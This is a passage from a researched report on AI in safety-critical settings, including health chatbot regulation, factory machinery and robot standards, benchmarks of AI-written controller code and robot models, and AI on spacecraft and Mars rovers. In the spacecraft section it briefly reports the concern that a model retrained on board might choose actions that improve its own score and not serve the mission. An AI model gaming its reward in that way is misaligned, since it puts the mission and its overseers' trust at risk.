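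An experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford supports the worry. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when tested on their own. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Users often left out important details or overlooked the right suggestion. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a company would have to test them with ordinary people to find out.

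The present rules also give companies a reason to avoid the FDA. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies stick to uses that don't trigger device rules, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig." A company that seeks authorization has to pay for studies, while a general chatbot can answer the same question without them.

Opponents of regulating general chatbots as medical devices argue that a legal test based on what people ask would also cover search engines, encyclopaedias and friends, because they give health advice too. Approval could take months for every new version of a model. A company that could not test millions of possible answers might block health questions, and a person with chest pain at night and no doctor to call would lose a source that might have told them to phone an ambulance. Consumer protection law can already deal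 with a chatbot that pretends to be a therapist, and courts can hold companies liable for harm.

Requiring full device approval for every general chatbot seems inappropriate, mainly because there is no defined task to approve. That argument is much weaker for a product that invites people to upload their medical records. Its maker plainly expects users to ask what the results mean, and a disclaimer doesn't change what the product is useful for. Regulators could treat such features as devices without treating the general chatbot as one, though they would still have to decide what to do when users paste the same results into the general version. In that case, requiring makers to test and publish how often the model fails to recognise an emergency would cost far less than approval.

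### Gaps in the evidence

The FDA's list shows how many AI devices are authorized for sale, but not how many hospitals use them or whether their patients do better. Recalls give some idea of what goes wrong. In 2025 Branden Lee and colleagues found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 AI devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. But a recall can be for a minor fault, and a model that misses too many tumours may never be recalled if nobody notices.

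Data from the TEMPO pilot may not show whether Cadence's software helps patients. People tend to start blood pressure treatment after a high reading, and their next readings are often lower even if nothing has changed. To show a benefit, Cadence would have to compare its patients with similar ones who don't use the software.

Very few studies count what clinical language models leave out of summaries in daily use. For thousands of patients, someone would have to read the whole record, decide what the summary should have contained and compare that with what it did contain. A hospital could begin with the facts that matter most, such as allergies, blood thinners and pending test results. Ordinary code can often find these in the record and check whether they appear in the summary.

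## Factory machines, robots and industrial control code

Factories have an advantage over hospitals and power grids because stopping a machine usually makes it safe. Factory safety rules therefore focus on stopping the machine before it reaches a person. Europe's new machinery law also covers AI that performs this task and might change after its safety tests.

### The Machinery Regulation and "self-evolving behaviour"

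The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Its Annex I determines who assesses a product:

- Part A lists products that always need an independent assessor. Two of its six categories concern AI: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such a system built in. For these machines, the assessor examines only the AI system.
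- Part B includes hand-fed metal presses, devices that detect people, and logic units for safety functions. Manufacturers may assess these themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement.
- Manufacturers assess all other machinery themselves.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A hand detector that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether a frozen model does. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues that even a model trained before sale may qualify if it adapts its behaviour during operation. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, four manufacturers' associations told the European Commission that the term's meaning was unsettled and asked for a delay of at least 24 months. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that independent assessment is crucial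 for such machines. The associations dropped the request in March 2026 without giving a reason.

The dispute matters less for devices that detect people, because a frozen detector outside Part A would still fall under Part B. Its manufacturer could then avoid an outside assessor only by following harmonised standards that cover AI, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported in August that no such standards existed for machinery. The definition matters more for safety software in neither list, such as a monitor that stops a crane from lifting too much. An outside assessor must examine the monitor if it is self-evolving, but otherwise the manufacturer can approve it without one. An official guide could settle the question, but the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) shows that the guide was still unfinished in April, and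 it will not be binding.

The regulation also requires a machine with a self-evolving control system to stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety decisions, and that data must be kept for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A detector would break this rule if it learned from workers' habits to treat a hand near the ram as normal. A welding robot could still learn a better speed within fixed limits.

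More detailed requirements, carried over from the AI Act, must apply by 2 August 2028. For the 18 months before then, manufacturers must meet the general requirements without AI standards written for machinery.

### What ISO 10218 requires of robots

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025. Part 1 is for robot makers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that combine a robot with tools, sensors and guards into a working cell. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reports that the new edition spells out functional safety requirements that the old one only implied.

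The standard grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a (least strict) to e (strictest). The previous edition required PL d for safety-related control functions in general. The new edition suggests a level for each function, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains. Designers can choose a different level if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment.

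| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous functions when someone presses the button | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Stops hazardous functions when a protective device triggers it | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 mm per second | PL d or SIL 2 |

The emergency stop has the lowest level of the three, which fits the Machinery Regulation's rule that emergency stops are only a backup for other protection. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only PL b.

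The standard also covers robots that work without fences. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as a person approaches. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but the standard limits the force and pressure of the contact. The standard distinguishes between contact that traps a hand and contact that pushes an arm aside.

ISO 10218 became a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, but under the old directive, which expires in January. The Commission and the standards bodies are reviewing about 670 machinery standards for use under the new regulation. They will add restrictions where a standard does not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A manufacturer that follows ISO 10218 may therefore still need separate evidence for an AI safety component.

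### How AI delay enlarges a robot cell

Speed and separation monitoring follows the same reasoning as the light curtain on a press, since the robot has to stop before the person reaches it. In simplified form:

minimum separation = approach speed × total stopping time + allowance

The allowance covers measurement errors and how far someone can reach before the sensor detects them. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second. The sensor takes 0.1 seconds, the safety controller another 0.1 and the brakes 0.3, for a total of 0.5 seconds. With an allowance of 0.2 metres, the minimum separation is 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.0 metre.

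If an AI model must first spend half a second interpreting a camera image, the required separation grows by 0.8 metres to 1.8 metres. For a robot with a reach of 1.5 metres, the circle that people must stay out of grows from about 20 square metres to 34. If the arm is also moving towards the person at 1 metre per second, it travels another half metre while the AI processes the image.

Designers can avoid this by keeping the AI out of the stopping process. A certified laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and a certified safety controller stops the robot when that distance falls to 1.0 metre, whatever the AI is doing. The AI can still use its camera to detect people 4 metres away and move the arm to the far side of the cell. A walking person takes almost two seconds to get from there to the stopping distance, so half a second of processing does no harm. If the AI misses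 someone, the scanner and controller still stop the robot, and the factory loses a few seconds of production.

This arrangement also makes the failure target achievable. At PL d, the protective stop must fail dangerously less often than once in a million hours. Engineers know how to show that a scanner, a controller and brakes meet this target.

However, the scanner protects only against hazards that depend on distance. If the AI opens the gripper while the arm is swinging, a metal part can fly well beyond 1 metre. The Machinery Regulation requires machines not to drop or eject what they are holding, so the gripper needs its own protection, such as a lock that keeps it closed while the arm is moving fast.

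### Few tests outside simulation

Language models could help with slower factory decisions, such as which machine handles which order. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt rated nine manufacturing applications on a five-level scale, from simulation only to certified use in a safety-critical role. Eight were at the lowest level, simulation only. The ninth ran on small tabletop robots that formed patterns, which is not a manufacturing task. None of the studies reported formally verifying that the model's output was safe before executing it.

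The review covers only language models combined with teams of controllers that learn by trial and error, and it is not presented as exhaustive. Five of the nine applications schedule factory work, and one of those five contains no language model. The other four include energy trading and supply chain negotiation. Companies may also run unpublished systems. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt know of a similar system, without a language model, that is used in real production, so manufacturers do not reject learned controllers on principle.

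The lack of verification is more worrying than the lack of factory trials, because checking can take little effort. Ordinary code can reject a schedule that sends a part to a machine under maintenance. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt recommend such filters, which are already standard in several systems without language models. They also found that none of the nine applications used retrieval to give the model current data about the factory.

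### Programs for industrial controllers

Language models are closer to practical use in writing control software. Most factory equipment runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that repeatedly read their sensors, run a program and update their outputs. Each cycle is called a scan and often finishes within about 10 milliseconds. Engineers write many of these programs in Structured Text, a language that resembles Pascal. A language model can draft such a program from a description like "start the pump when the tank is full, and stop it after 30 seconds".

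A compiler translates the draft into code that the controller can run and rejects errors in grammar or data types, but it can't check whether the pump should run for 30 seconds or 3. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, therefore ran generated programs in simulation and compared their outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. They tested eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 301 tasks.

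| Method | Programs that compile | Programs with correct outputs in every scan |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, average of eight models | 84.9% | 74.6% |
| One attempt, GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 84.4% |
| LLM4PLC, average of eight models | 90.5% | 74.4% |
| Agents4PLC, average of eight models | 88.2% | 76.3% |
| CycleGen, average of eight models | 94.9% | 83.3% |

LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC are earlier systems that plan the program and correct it after compiler errors. Chen and colleagues had to partly rebuild both systems and left out their formal verification, so the originals may perform better than the table shows. LLM4PLC's result shows that fixing compiler errors can increase the number of programs that run without increasing the number that work correctly.

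CycleGen, the researchers' own method, uses one model to generate tests and then five programs. It repairs compiler errors and picks the program that does best on the tests. Because the same model writes the tests and the programs, a misreading of the task can lead to the same mistake in each.

The models failed more often on tasks with longer reference programs. In single attempts, they got 87% of tasks right when the reference program had at most 20 lines, but 49% when it had more than 80. Even at CycleGen's average of 83%, if a machine needed ten such programs and the errors were independent, there would be only about a 16% chance that all ten were correct.

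Some errors in control code disappear after a short time. In one task, GPT-4o had to write a program that moves four stored bits along by one place. If the bits start as 1111 and the new bit is 0, the result should be 0111. GPT-4o's program copied the 0 into the first place, then copied the first place into the second, and so on, which gave 0000. The outputs stayed wrong for two scans, until a reset made them match the correct outputs again. If each 1 marked a defective part on a conveyor, the program would have lost track of three defective parts.

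Chen and colleagues examined 157 programs from five models that compiled and ran but behaved wrongly. Checking only the final scan would have missed 98 of them, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. Many of the errors involved arithmetic, the timing of output changes, or the order and timing of steps. Half of the benchmark's tasks have 15 scans or fewer, so a program that passes may still fail in a situation the test did not include. The simulation also uses artificial time and cannot show whether a real controller would finish each scan on schedule.

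A model checker can cover situations that nobody thought to simulate. It explores every state that a mathematical model of the program can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule, such as that the ram never moves while the guard is open. A program with 10 on/off inputs and 20 stored on/off values can have a billion combinations, far too many to test by hand. But the model checker only checks the rules it is given. If nobody writes the rule that closing the guard must not restart the press, a program with that fault will pass.

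*SemaPLC* (2026) describes an agent that may deliver a program only after the program passes a set of checks. Chen and colleagues rebuilt this system with GPT-4o and ran it on their 301 tasks. Its checks rejected 42 correct programs and accepted 75 programs, six of which (8%) were wrong. That is too many for a safety function, but the checks could still save engineers time on ordinary production code.

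Engineers also need to control what happens after the tests. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant that uses documents about a specific plant. Its access increases in steps from answering questions to installing code, and an engineer controls every step that has real effects. For a press, the assistant could reasonably draft the program that counts parts, while the guard interlock stays in a separate safety controller. The interlock's program is short enough for engineers to check every rule.

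### Robots driven by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bottle in the rack", and outputs the robot's movements. A factory could give a robot a new task in words instead of programming it. But the model has no list of forbidden movements that engineers could inspect.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, tested 24 such models on simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot broke any limit that applied to the task, such as a contact force of 200 newtons, a 15-degree tilt of a carried object or a 5-millimetre shift of an object the robot should have left alone. Fifteen models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but broke a limit in 18% to 28% of runs. In the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke a limit.

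Moving a cup by 6 millimetres counts as a violation, and the simulated scenes contain no people, so the violations in a quarter of runs should not be read as injuries. The figures show that a high success rate is poor evidence of safety. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded far more often than the older OpenVLA-7B but broke the limits in more of its runs.

Fan and colleagues also tried to make a model safer by training it further to prefer runs labelled safe over runs labelled unsafe. On one group of tabletop tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, so unsafe runs fell by more than a third. A robot that performed 60 such tasks an hour would still break a limit in five or six of them. The researchers used the same limits to label the runs and to measure the improvement, so the training may not help with hazards outside those limits.

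Another approach corrects the model's movements without changing the model. AEGIS does this with control barrier functions. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) instead applies constraints while the model is generating the movement. Its tests compare the two methods on tasks with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path, and the simulator supplies the exact position of every obstacle. This is a fair way to compare control methods, but a factory robot has to find obstacles with its own sensors, and the constraints can't keep its arm away from something its camera misses, such as a glass panel.

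*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) introduces another benchmark, with 19,700 collision-free demonstrations for training, because the safety of these models under strict constraints "remains largely unverified". For now, a factory that uses such a model should treat it like any other AI the designer cannot verify and rely on a separate scanner, speed limit and force limit to protect people.

### Language models in hazard analysis

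All of these protections depend on someone first identifying the hazard. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery risk assessment, engineers list what could go wrong, estimate the risk and decide what protection the machine needs. A language model can draft such a list in minutes, but if the list omits a hazard, the machine will have no safety function for it.

In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) tested ChatGPT on four machines from a published German safety report. ChatGPT had to identify hazards and estimate the required performance level for each safety function. After it answered, Iyenghar prompted it a second time, to reassess the risks with protective measures in place.

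| Machine and hazard | Correct level | First answer | After the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorised gate: crushing | c | d | c |
| Weaving machine: crushed fingers | d | d | d |
| Driverless transport vehicle: hitting a worker | d | d | c |
| Printing press: moving too fast with the guard open | d | d | c |

For the vehicle and the printing press, ChatGPT had the right answer and then lowered it. PL c allows up to three times as many dangerous failures per hour as PL d. One likely reason for the mistake is that ChatGPT treated the protection as a reason to require less of it, even though a vehicle's brake, for example, has to be reliable because people depend on it.

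Experts corrected both errors, and Iyenghar reports that after their review all the levels matched the published ones. This is unsurprising because the correct answers were available for comparison. The panel included specialists from innotec, the safety consultancy where Iyenghar also works. Iyenghar estimates that ChatGPT cut the time needed by 30% to 60%, but a less experienced team without the published answers might have accepted the lower levels.

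The study also provides little evidence on whether ChatGPT can find hazards unaided, because the prompts already named the main ones. For the weaving machine, Iyenghar asked ChatGPT to focus on crushing between two specific parts when the machine restarts unexpectedly. ChatGPT is now much better than the version Iyenghar used, so the test would be worth repeating with prompts that only describe the machine.

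Engineers can also give the model a more structured task. In *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, a language model first turns a short description of the system into a fuller one with requirements, and engineers review the result. After the review, the model proposes hazards, using safety documents that the tool retrieves. In a limited test on a manufacturing task shared by people and robots, this method produced a better and clearer list of hazards than an ordinary language model and took experts less time than the usual workshops. But the list was less complete than one experts made on their own.

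Other work also favours using language models as assistants. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compared the models' hazard analyses and safety goals with those of experienced engineers and concluded that the models can support the engineers but not replace them. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, see substantial benefits but warn that the tools pose significant risks without safeguards. They also point out that engineers can be too distrustful of a useful tool.

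Whether the engineers or the model list hazards first may matter as much as the choice of model. If engineers start from the model's list, they may check each entry carefully but never ask what is missing. If they make their own list first, the model can only add to it. This saves less time, but missing a hazard is far worse than spending an extra hour of an engineer's time. The model can still help, as ChatGPT did in Iyenghar's study by suggesting extra scenarios.

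### Missing evidence from working factories

No study described here measured whether AI makes factory work safer or more dangerous, and accident records are unlikely to show which soon. A contractor analysing accidents with high-risk machinery for the European Commission found national data inconsistent and lacking in detail. Participants in the April meeting asked for more investigation of whether the machine itself was at fault. Records that omit the machine's role will rarely show whether an AI in it contributed.

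A large manufacturer could collect better data itself. If it ran 500 robots for 6,000 hours each in a year without injuring anyone, it would reach the three million hours needed to show a rate below one injury per million hours. That rate would apply to the whole cell, including its scanners and brakes, and not to the AI alone.

The manufacturer could judge the AI by counting how often the scanner has to stop the robot. If the AI is supposed to keep the arm away from people, many of these stops will be failures of the AI, and the manufacturer can learn from them without anyone being hurt. Engineers would still have to review each stop, because someone may have run into the cell too fast for any system to have avoided the stop. None of the nine applications in Bahrpeyma and Reichelt's review could provide such a count, because none had run on a factory floor.

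## Spacecraft and mission operations

Almost no spacecraft can be repaired after launch, whereas a factory can stop a robot, inspect it and replace the failed part. Engineers on Earth may learn of a fault only after it has destroyed the mission. They have hours to check a plan that AI produces on the ground, but may have no time to check an onboard AI's actions before it takes them.

### Conditions that limit AI in space

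Mars is on average 225 million km from Earth, according to NASA, so a radio command takes 12.5 minutes to get there. In December 2025 the distance was about 362 million km and the delay 20 minutes, so an engineer waited at least 40 minutes to see the effect of a command. Satellites near Earth respond almost at once, but a ground station can reach them only while they pass overhead, often for less than ten minutes.

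Radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory. Suppose a neural network stores the parameter 0.5 as a standard 32-bit number. Flipping the last bit changes the parameter by less than a ten-millionth, but flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸ and makes the network's output useless. Engineers add check bits that reveal such errors, reload parameters from a clean copy, or run several computers and compare their answers.

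Processors that withstand radiation are slow. The main computer of NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, uses a hardened version of the chip in Apple's 1998 iMac. It runs at up to 200 megahertz with 256 megabytes of working memory. The rover's power source supplied about 110 watts at launch, while a single data centre GPU can draw 700 watts.

Training data are scarce too, since nobody has close-up photographs of an asteroid before the first spacecraft arrives. Developers fill the gap with simulated images, but NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a page in its software handbook, warns that a model trained on simulations adds its own errors to those in the simulations.

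Space agencies write most of their own safety requirements and impose them on companies by contract. Even the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which a university runs for NASA, has to follow NASA's software rules only as far as its contract specifies. The EU AI Act doesn't list spacecraft, and launch licences mainly protect the public, so the agency or company running a mission largely decides how much evidence an AI needs.

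### Fault protection and safe mode

Spacecraft handle many faults themselves through fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). For example, if one of three gyroscopes shows the craft spinning while the other two show it still, the software detects the disagreement. If a star-tracking camera also shows no spin, the software isolates the fault to the first gyroscope and recovers by ignoring it.

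If the software cannot resolve a fault, it puts the craft into safe mode. The craft typically switches off its instruments, turns any solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. NASA's New Horizons probe went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto. Engineers restored normal operations within three days, even though signals took nine hours to make the round trip.

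Safe mode works only if the spacecraft can safely wait for instructions from Earth. Perseverance took about seven minutes to descend through the Martian atmosphere, but its signals took eleven minutes to reach Earth, so the rover was already on the ground when controllers saw the descent begin.

A craft entering orbit has to fire its engine at the right place and for long enough, or it flies past the planet. In December 2010 the engine of Japan's Akatsuki probe malfunctioned at Venus, and the computer shut it down less than three minutes into a 12-minute burn. The probe survived but failed to enter orbit, and its next chance came five years later. For such burns, engineers may program the craft to switch to backup equipment and continue the burn instead of entering safe mode.

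### What European guidance asks for

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes the standards that European space projects use. Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) contains advice rather than requirements. It applies the existing software categories to AI, and a backup can lower a model's category by one step.

| Category | Software it covers | Advice for machine learning |
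|---|---|---|
| A | Failure could be catastrophic, for example fatal, and there is no backup | Outside the handbook's scope |
| B | Failure could be catastrophic but there is a backup, or could end the mission and there is none | Failure analysis, protection around the model, and separate hardware for the model and its protection |
| C | Failure could end the mission but there is a backup, or could seriously reduce its results and there is none | Failure analysis, and protection where a failure could end the mission |
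| D | Failure could seriously reduce the results but there is a backup, or would have only minor effects | Failure analysis |

The backup can be hardware, a procedure for operators or other software, but backup software falls into the stricter category itself. For example, if an AI steers a crewed lander and a conventional program can take over, the AI moves from category A to category B, and the conventional program is in category A. The developer still has to produce category A software, but it can be much simpler than the AI.

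In the failure analysis, engineers consider what would happen if each function gave no output, a wrong output or a late one. They then surround the model with what ECSS calls a safety cage, a form of runtime assurance. ECSS advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", so engineers build the cage from ordinary software or hardware.

One of its hypothetical examples is a lunar lander that uses an AI's estimate of its height above the surface to time the firing of its engine. Suppose the lander is falling at 30 metres per second and the engine can slow it by 3 metres per second every second. It needs 30² ÷ (2 × 3) = 150 metres to stop. If the AI's estimates are 10% too high, the engine fires at a true height of 136 metres and the lander hits the ground at 9 metres per second. If they are 10% too low, the lander stops 17 metres up and wastes fuel, but it can survive this if it has enough fuel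 left.

ECSS suggests running a conventional height calculation alongside the AI and checking whether the incoming data resemble the training data. The conventional result would count for more as the lander descends. This is sensible because the AI's extra precision is worth little if an occasional large error destroys the lander.

Another example is a spacecraft that uses AI to measure its distance from a satellite it is approaching, based on camera images. A Kalman filter, a standard method of combining predictions with measurements, calculates upper and lower limits for each new measurement. If the AI's measurement falls outside these limits, the spacecraft can use other sensors or move away. This check would catch a sudden jump of 5 metres but might miss an error that grows by a centimetre per reading, particularly if the filter uses the AI's own measurements. The filter therefore also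 needs data from an independent sensor.

ECSS considers onboard retraining unsuitable for most space systems. These spacecraft lack the computing power, engineers would need large amounts of data to check the result, and the model might start choosing actions that improve its own score instead of the mission. ECSS recommends sending selected data to Earth and retraining there.

Binding rules may follow, since ECSS (2025) listed a standard for machine learning software as planned or in production in its October 2025 document list. That standard may still allow exceptions, because projects can adapt the general software standard to their own needs, including the version revised in April 2025 (ECSS, 2025).

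### NASA's rules for conventional software and AI

NASA's software requirements, NPR 7150.2D (NASA, 2022), sort software into classes by use. Class A is for spacecraft that carry people and class B is for other spacecraft. Classes C and D cover mission support and basic research, and classes E and F cover early concepts and office software. Developers of class A software need at least level 3 on CMMI, a five-level scale of how well an organisation manages software development. Class B normally requires level 2.

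Safety-critical software has further requirements. Among other things, it must:

- start in a known safe state and be able to put the system into one
- detect unintended changes to its memory and recover
- respond to a problem quickly enough to prevent the hazard
- require two separate actions before an operator can override it
- prevent any single software event from setting off an identified hazard.

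If firing an engine at the wrong time is an identified hazard, the last rule means that an AI's command alone must not be able to cause it.

NASA also requires tests to show that each condition in a safety-critical decision can change the outcome on its own, whereas the European standards require this only for category A. The number of independent paths through each component should not exceed 15. Both rules suit ordinary code, but a neural network could satisfy them easily because its program contains almost no decisions. According to NASA's handbook, ordinary code coverage does not apply to neural networks, and developers should instead show that each component of the network affects the output. This would reveal unused parts of the network but would not show whether its answers are correct.

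For now, NASA recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical work unless the responsible authority approves a safety case and risk controls. On the same page, NASA permits AI in safety-critical code if the project justifies it and checks its plans for training and testing, but warns that "No provable means yet exists" to certify it for such roles. A project manager could use this guidance to argue for or against using AI, and the outcome will depend heavily on who reviews the safety case.

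The current rules expire on 8 March 2027. In May 2026 NASA (2026) mentioned plans for a successor, NPR 7150.2E, but described no AI requirements for it. In February, NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* (2026) listed the quality of training data as one of the most critical factors in reliability.

### Planning a Mars drive on the ground

Perseverance's two AI-planned drives in December 2025 covered 210 and 246 metres. The second drive took two and a half hours. If a driver on Earth had checked the result after every 10 metres, that drive would have required 25 waits of 40 minutes for signals, or almost 17 hours of waiting. Drivers therefore send a whole route at once as a series of waypoints. The rover can steer around obstacles between waypoints but cannot see far ahead.

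Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how its model Claude planned the rover's routes. JPL engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. Claude analysed orbital images, joined 10-metre segments into a path, and critiqued and revised its plan. It also wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

The engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted position and hazards along the route. The rover drivers also reviewed the plan and divided the route more finely in one narrow corridor, where they could see sand ripples more clearly in ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen. Anthropic reports that only minor changes were needed. NASA's statement that the AI created the route without input from human planners is true only of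 the first draft.

These checks covered different risks. The simulation could catch a command that the flight software would reject or a slope too steep for the rover, but it could not reliably catch soft sand that was missing from the map. NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in sand in 2009 and never drove again. The drivers' photographs were partly independent of the map, so the drivers' review was more valuable than a second look at the same map.

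The engineers estimate that Claude will halve planning time, but two drives are too few to confirm this or to show that the routes are safe. Even if 78% of such plans failed, two in a row would succeed about 5% of the time. The checks are what justify using Claude here, and the daily schedule leaves time for them.

### AI that acts on board

A small satellite called InnoCube provided a more direct test of a learned controller. *LeLaR* (2025) describes how the controller learned to turn the satellite by trial and error, entirely in simulation. It turns the satellite by using motors to spin reaction wheels in the opposite direction. If the simulated satellite is easier to turn than the real one, the controller may turn the real one too slowly or overshoot.

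The University of Würzburg (2025) reports that the AI turned the InnoCube satellite from its starting position to a set target during a nine-minute pass on 30 October 2025. AlphaGalileo's *World Premiere in Space* adds that the AI was later tested several more times. The university had planned to run the AI only after InnoCube had completed its main objectives, which limited the harm a failure could do to the mission. A telescope that must never point at the Sun would need a conventional check on every turn.

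In May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory used reinforcement learning to fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that moves around inside the International Space Station. The university's test came later, although the university called it a world first.

In their 2025 paper, Somrita Banerjee, Abhishek Cauligi and Marco Pavone used Astrobee to test a design that depends less on the AI. A neural network guesses a path, and a conventional program improves it step by step until it satisfies every constraint, such as keeping clear of walls. Starting from the network's guess cut the number of steps by 60% for movements with rotation, and by 50% around obstacles like those in the network's training data.

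The conventional program still determines the final path, so a bad guess should delay the program rather than cause a collision. This works well for a robot in a quiet corridor, but during a landing the program might run out of time before it finds a safe path, so the lander would need an older plan to fall back on.

Some on-board AI can do little damage because it controls only what a satellite observes. In July 2025, JPL described a test on the briefcase-sized satellite CogniSAT-6. The satellite looked about 500 km ahead, used AI to find clouds, and pointed its camera at clear ground, all in 60 to 90 seconds. An error such as mistaking snow for cloud would make the satellite miss a picture.

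A newer case from Mars involves more risk, although it uses conventional image matching rather than a learned model. In February 2026 the Perseverance rover began locating itself by comparing its photographs with an orbital map. The process takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 centimetres. The software had found the right position in all 264 tests on data from earlier stops, which suggests an error rate below about 1.1% if future terrain is similar.

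The calculation runs on a commercial processor that once relayed messages to the Ingenuity helicopter and is more than 100 times faster than the rover's main computers. JPL runs the calculation several times, and a main computer compares the results. During testing, this check led engineers to about 25 damaged bits in the processor's memory, which they now avoid. A learned model on such hardware would need the same protection.

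| Case | What the AI decides | Where it runs | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perseverance drives | Waypoints for a day's drive | On the ground | Simulation and review by drivers |
| InnoCube | How fast to spin the wheels | On board | Test planned for after the main objectives |
| Astrobee path planning | First guess at a path | On board | Conventional program enforces the constraints |
| CogniSAT-6 | Where to point the camera | On board | A mistake costs only a picture |

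### Language models for operators and crews

On the ground, language models can help with the large amount of paperwork that a mission produces. NASA suggests using AI to collect the requirements that apply to a project, draft checklists for reviews and find lessons from earlier missions. It has already used AI to help update its guidance on software requirements and test plans. Qualified staff must approve the AI's results, and the project should record who reviewed which version. Reviewers should also compare the draft with the original rules to catch missing requirements.

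Hardware is the first obstacle to running a language model on board a spacecraft. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter, more than 30 times what Perseverance's main computer has. It also needs roughly 16 billion calculations per token, so at 200 million calculations a second, each token would take 80 seconds and a 100-token answer more than two hours. NASA is developing a processor with at least 100 times the capacity of current space computers, which could produce the same answer in about 80 seconds, given enough memory.

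Language models already run in low Earth orbit, where power is easier to supply. In 2025, Meta and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton put a version of Llama 3.2 on a computer in the International Space Station to help astronauts look things up without a link to Earth. Later that year, the US company Starcloud ran Google's Gemma model on a satellite that carried an Nvidia H100 chip. These projects show that the hardware can run a language model in orbit, but they provide little evidence about how it would withstand years of radiation on the way to Mars or how often the models' answers are right.

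NASA and Google have tested an AI medical assistant for crews who cannot wait for a doctor on Earth to respond. In 2025 three physicians, one of them an astronaut, assessed it on three scenarios. They rated its diagnosis and treatment plan 88% likely to be correct for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for pain in the side. Those scores are encouraging for a crew with no other help, but a wrong answer about appendicitis could be fatal, and three scenarios cover very little of medicine.

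### When help from Earth would come too late

Supporters of autonomy argue that an imperfect decision made on board is better than a perfect one that arrives too late to save the spacecraft. Suppose a leak near Mars would empty a fuel tank in 30 minutes. With a 20-minute signal delay each way, even an instant reply from Earth would arrive 10 minutes too late. If such leaks occurred on 1% of missions and always destroyed the spacecraft unless it responded on board, an AI that stopped 80% of them would reduce these losses from 1% of missions to 0.2%.

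But the AI can also act when nothing is wrong. If it ruins one mission in 100 by closing a healthy valve, total losses rise to about 1.2%, and the craft would be safer without it. To do more good than harm, it has to cause fewer than 0.8 losses per 100 missions. Engineers would need about 375 consecutive simulated missions without a fatal false alarm to show this with 95% confidence.

Critics reply that a simulator contains only the faults that someone thought to include. Flight experience cannot make up for the missing faults, because only about ten spacecraft have landed on Mars and operated there. Showing that a landing system succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 consecutive successful landings with the same design. Conventional landing software has also flown too few times to show this, but engineers can inspect its rules and test its parts separately.

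The signal delay is a strong argument for automation, but not necessarily for machine learning. A pressure sensor and a simple rule could close the leaking valve. Perseverance used conventional software to match camera images to a map and land without help from Earth. A learned model is more useful for tasks where nobody can write an adequate rule, such as recognising dangerous rocks in unfamiliar light. Even then, its output can go to a conventional controller that limits what the craft does.

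### Missing evidence from critical phases

None of these flights put a learned model in charge of a landing, an orbit insertion or a crew's life support. An ESA project that aims to help extend the European handbook tests verification methods on camera-based navigation, Earth observation and anomaly detection in satellite data. The project may improve those methods, but it will not show how a model behaves in the last seconds before touchdown.

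The published cases are also mostly successes, often described by the organisations that built the AI. NASA and Anthropic do not report how many routes Claude drafted before the two that Perseverance drove, or how many of those drafts contained a hazard. Without those numbers, readers cannot tell how much of the safety came from Claude and how much from the people checking its work.

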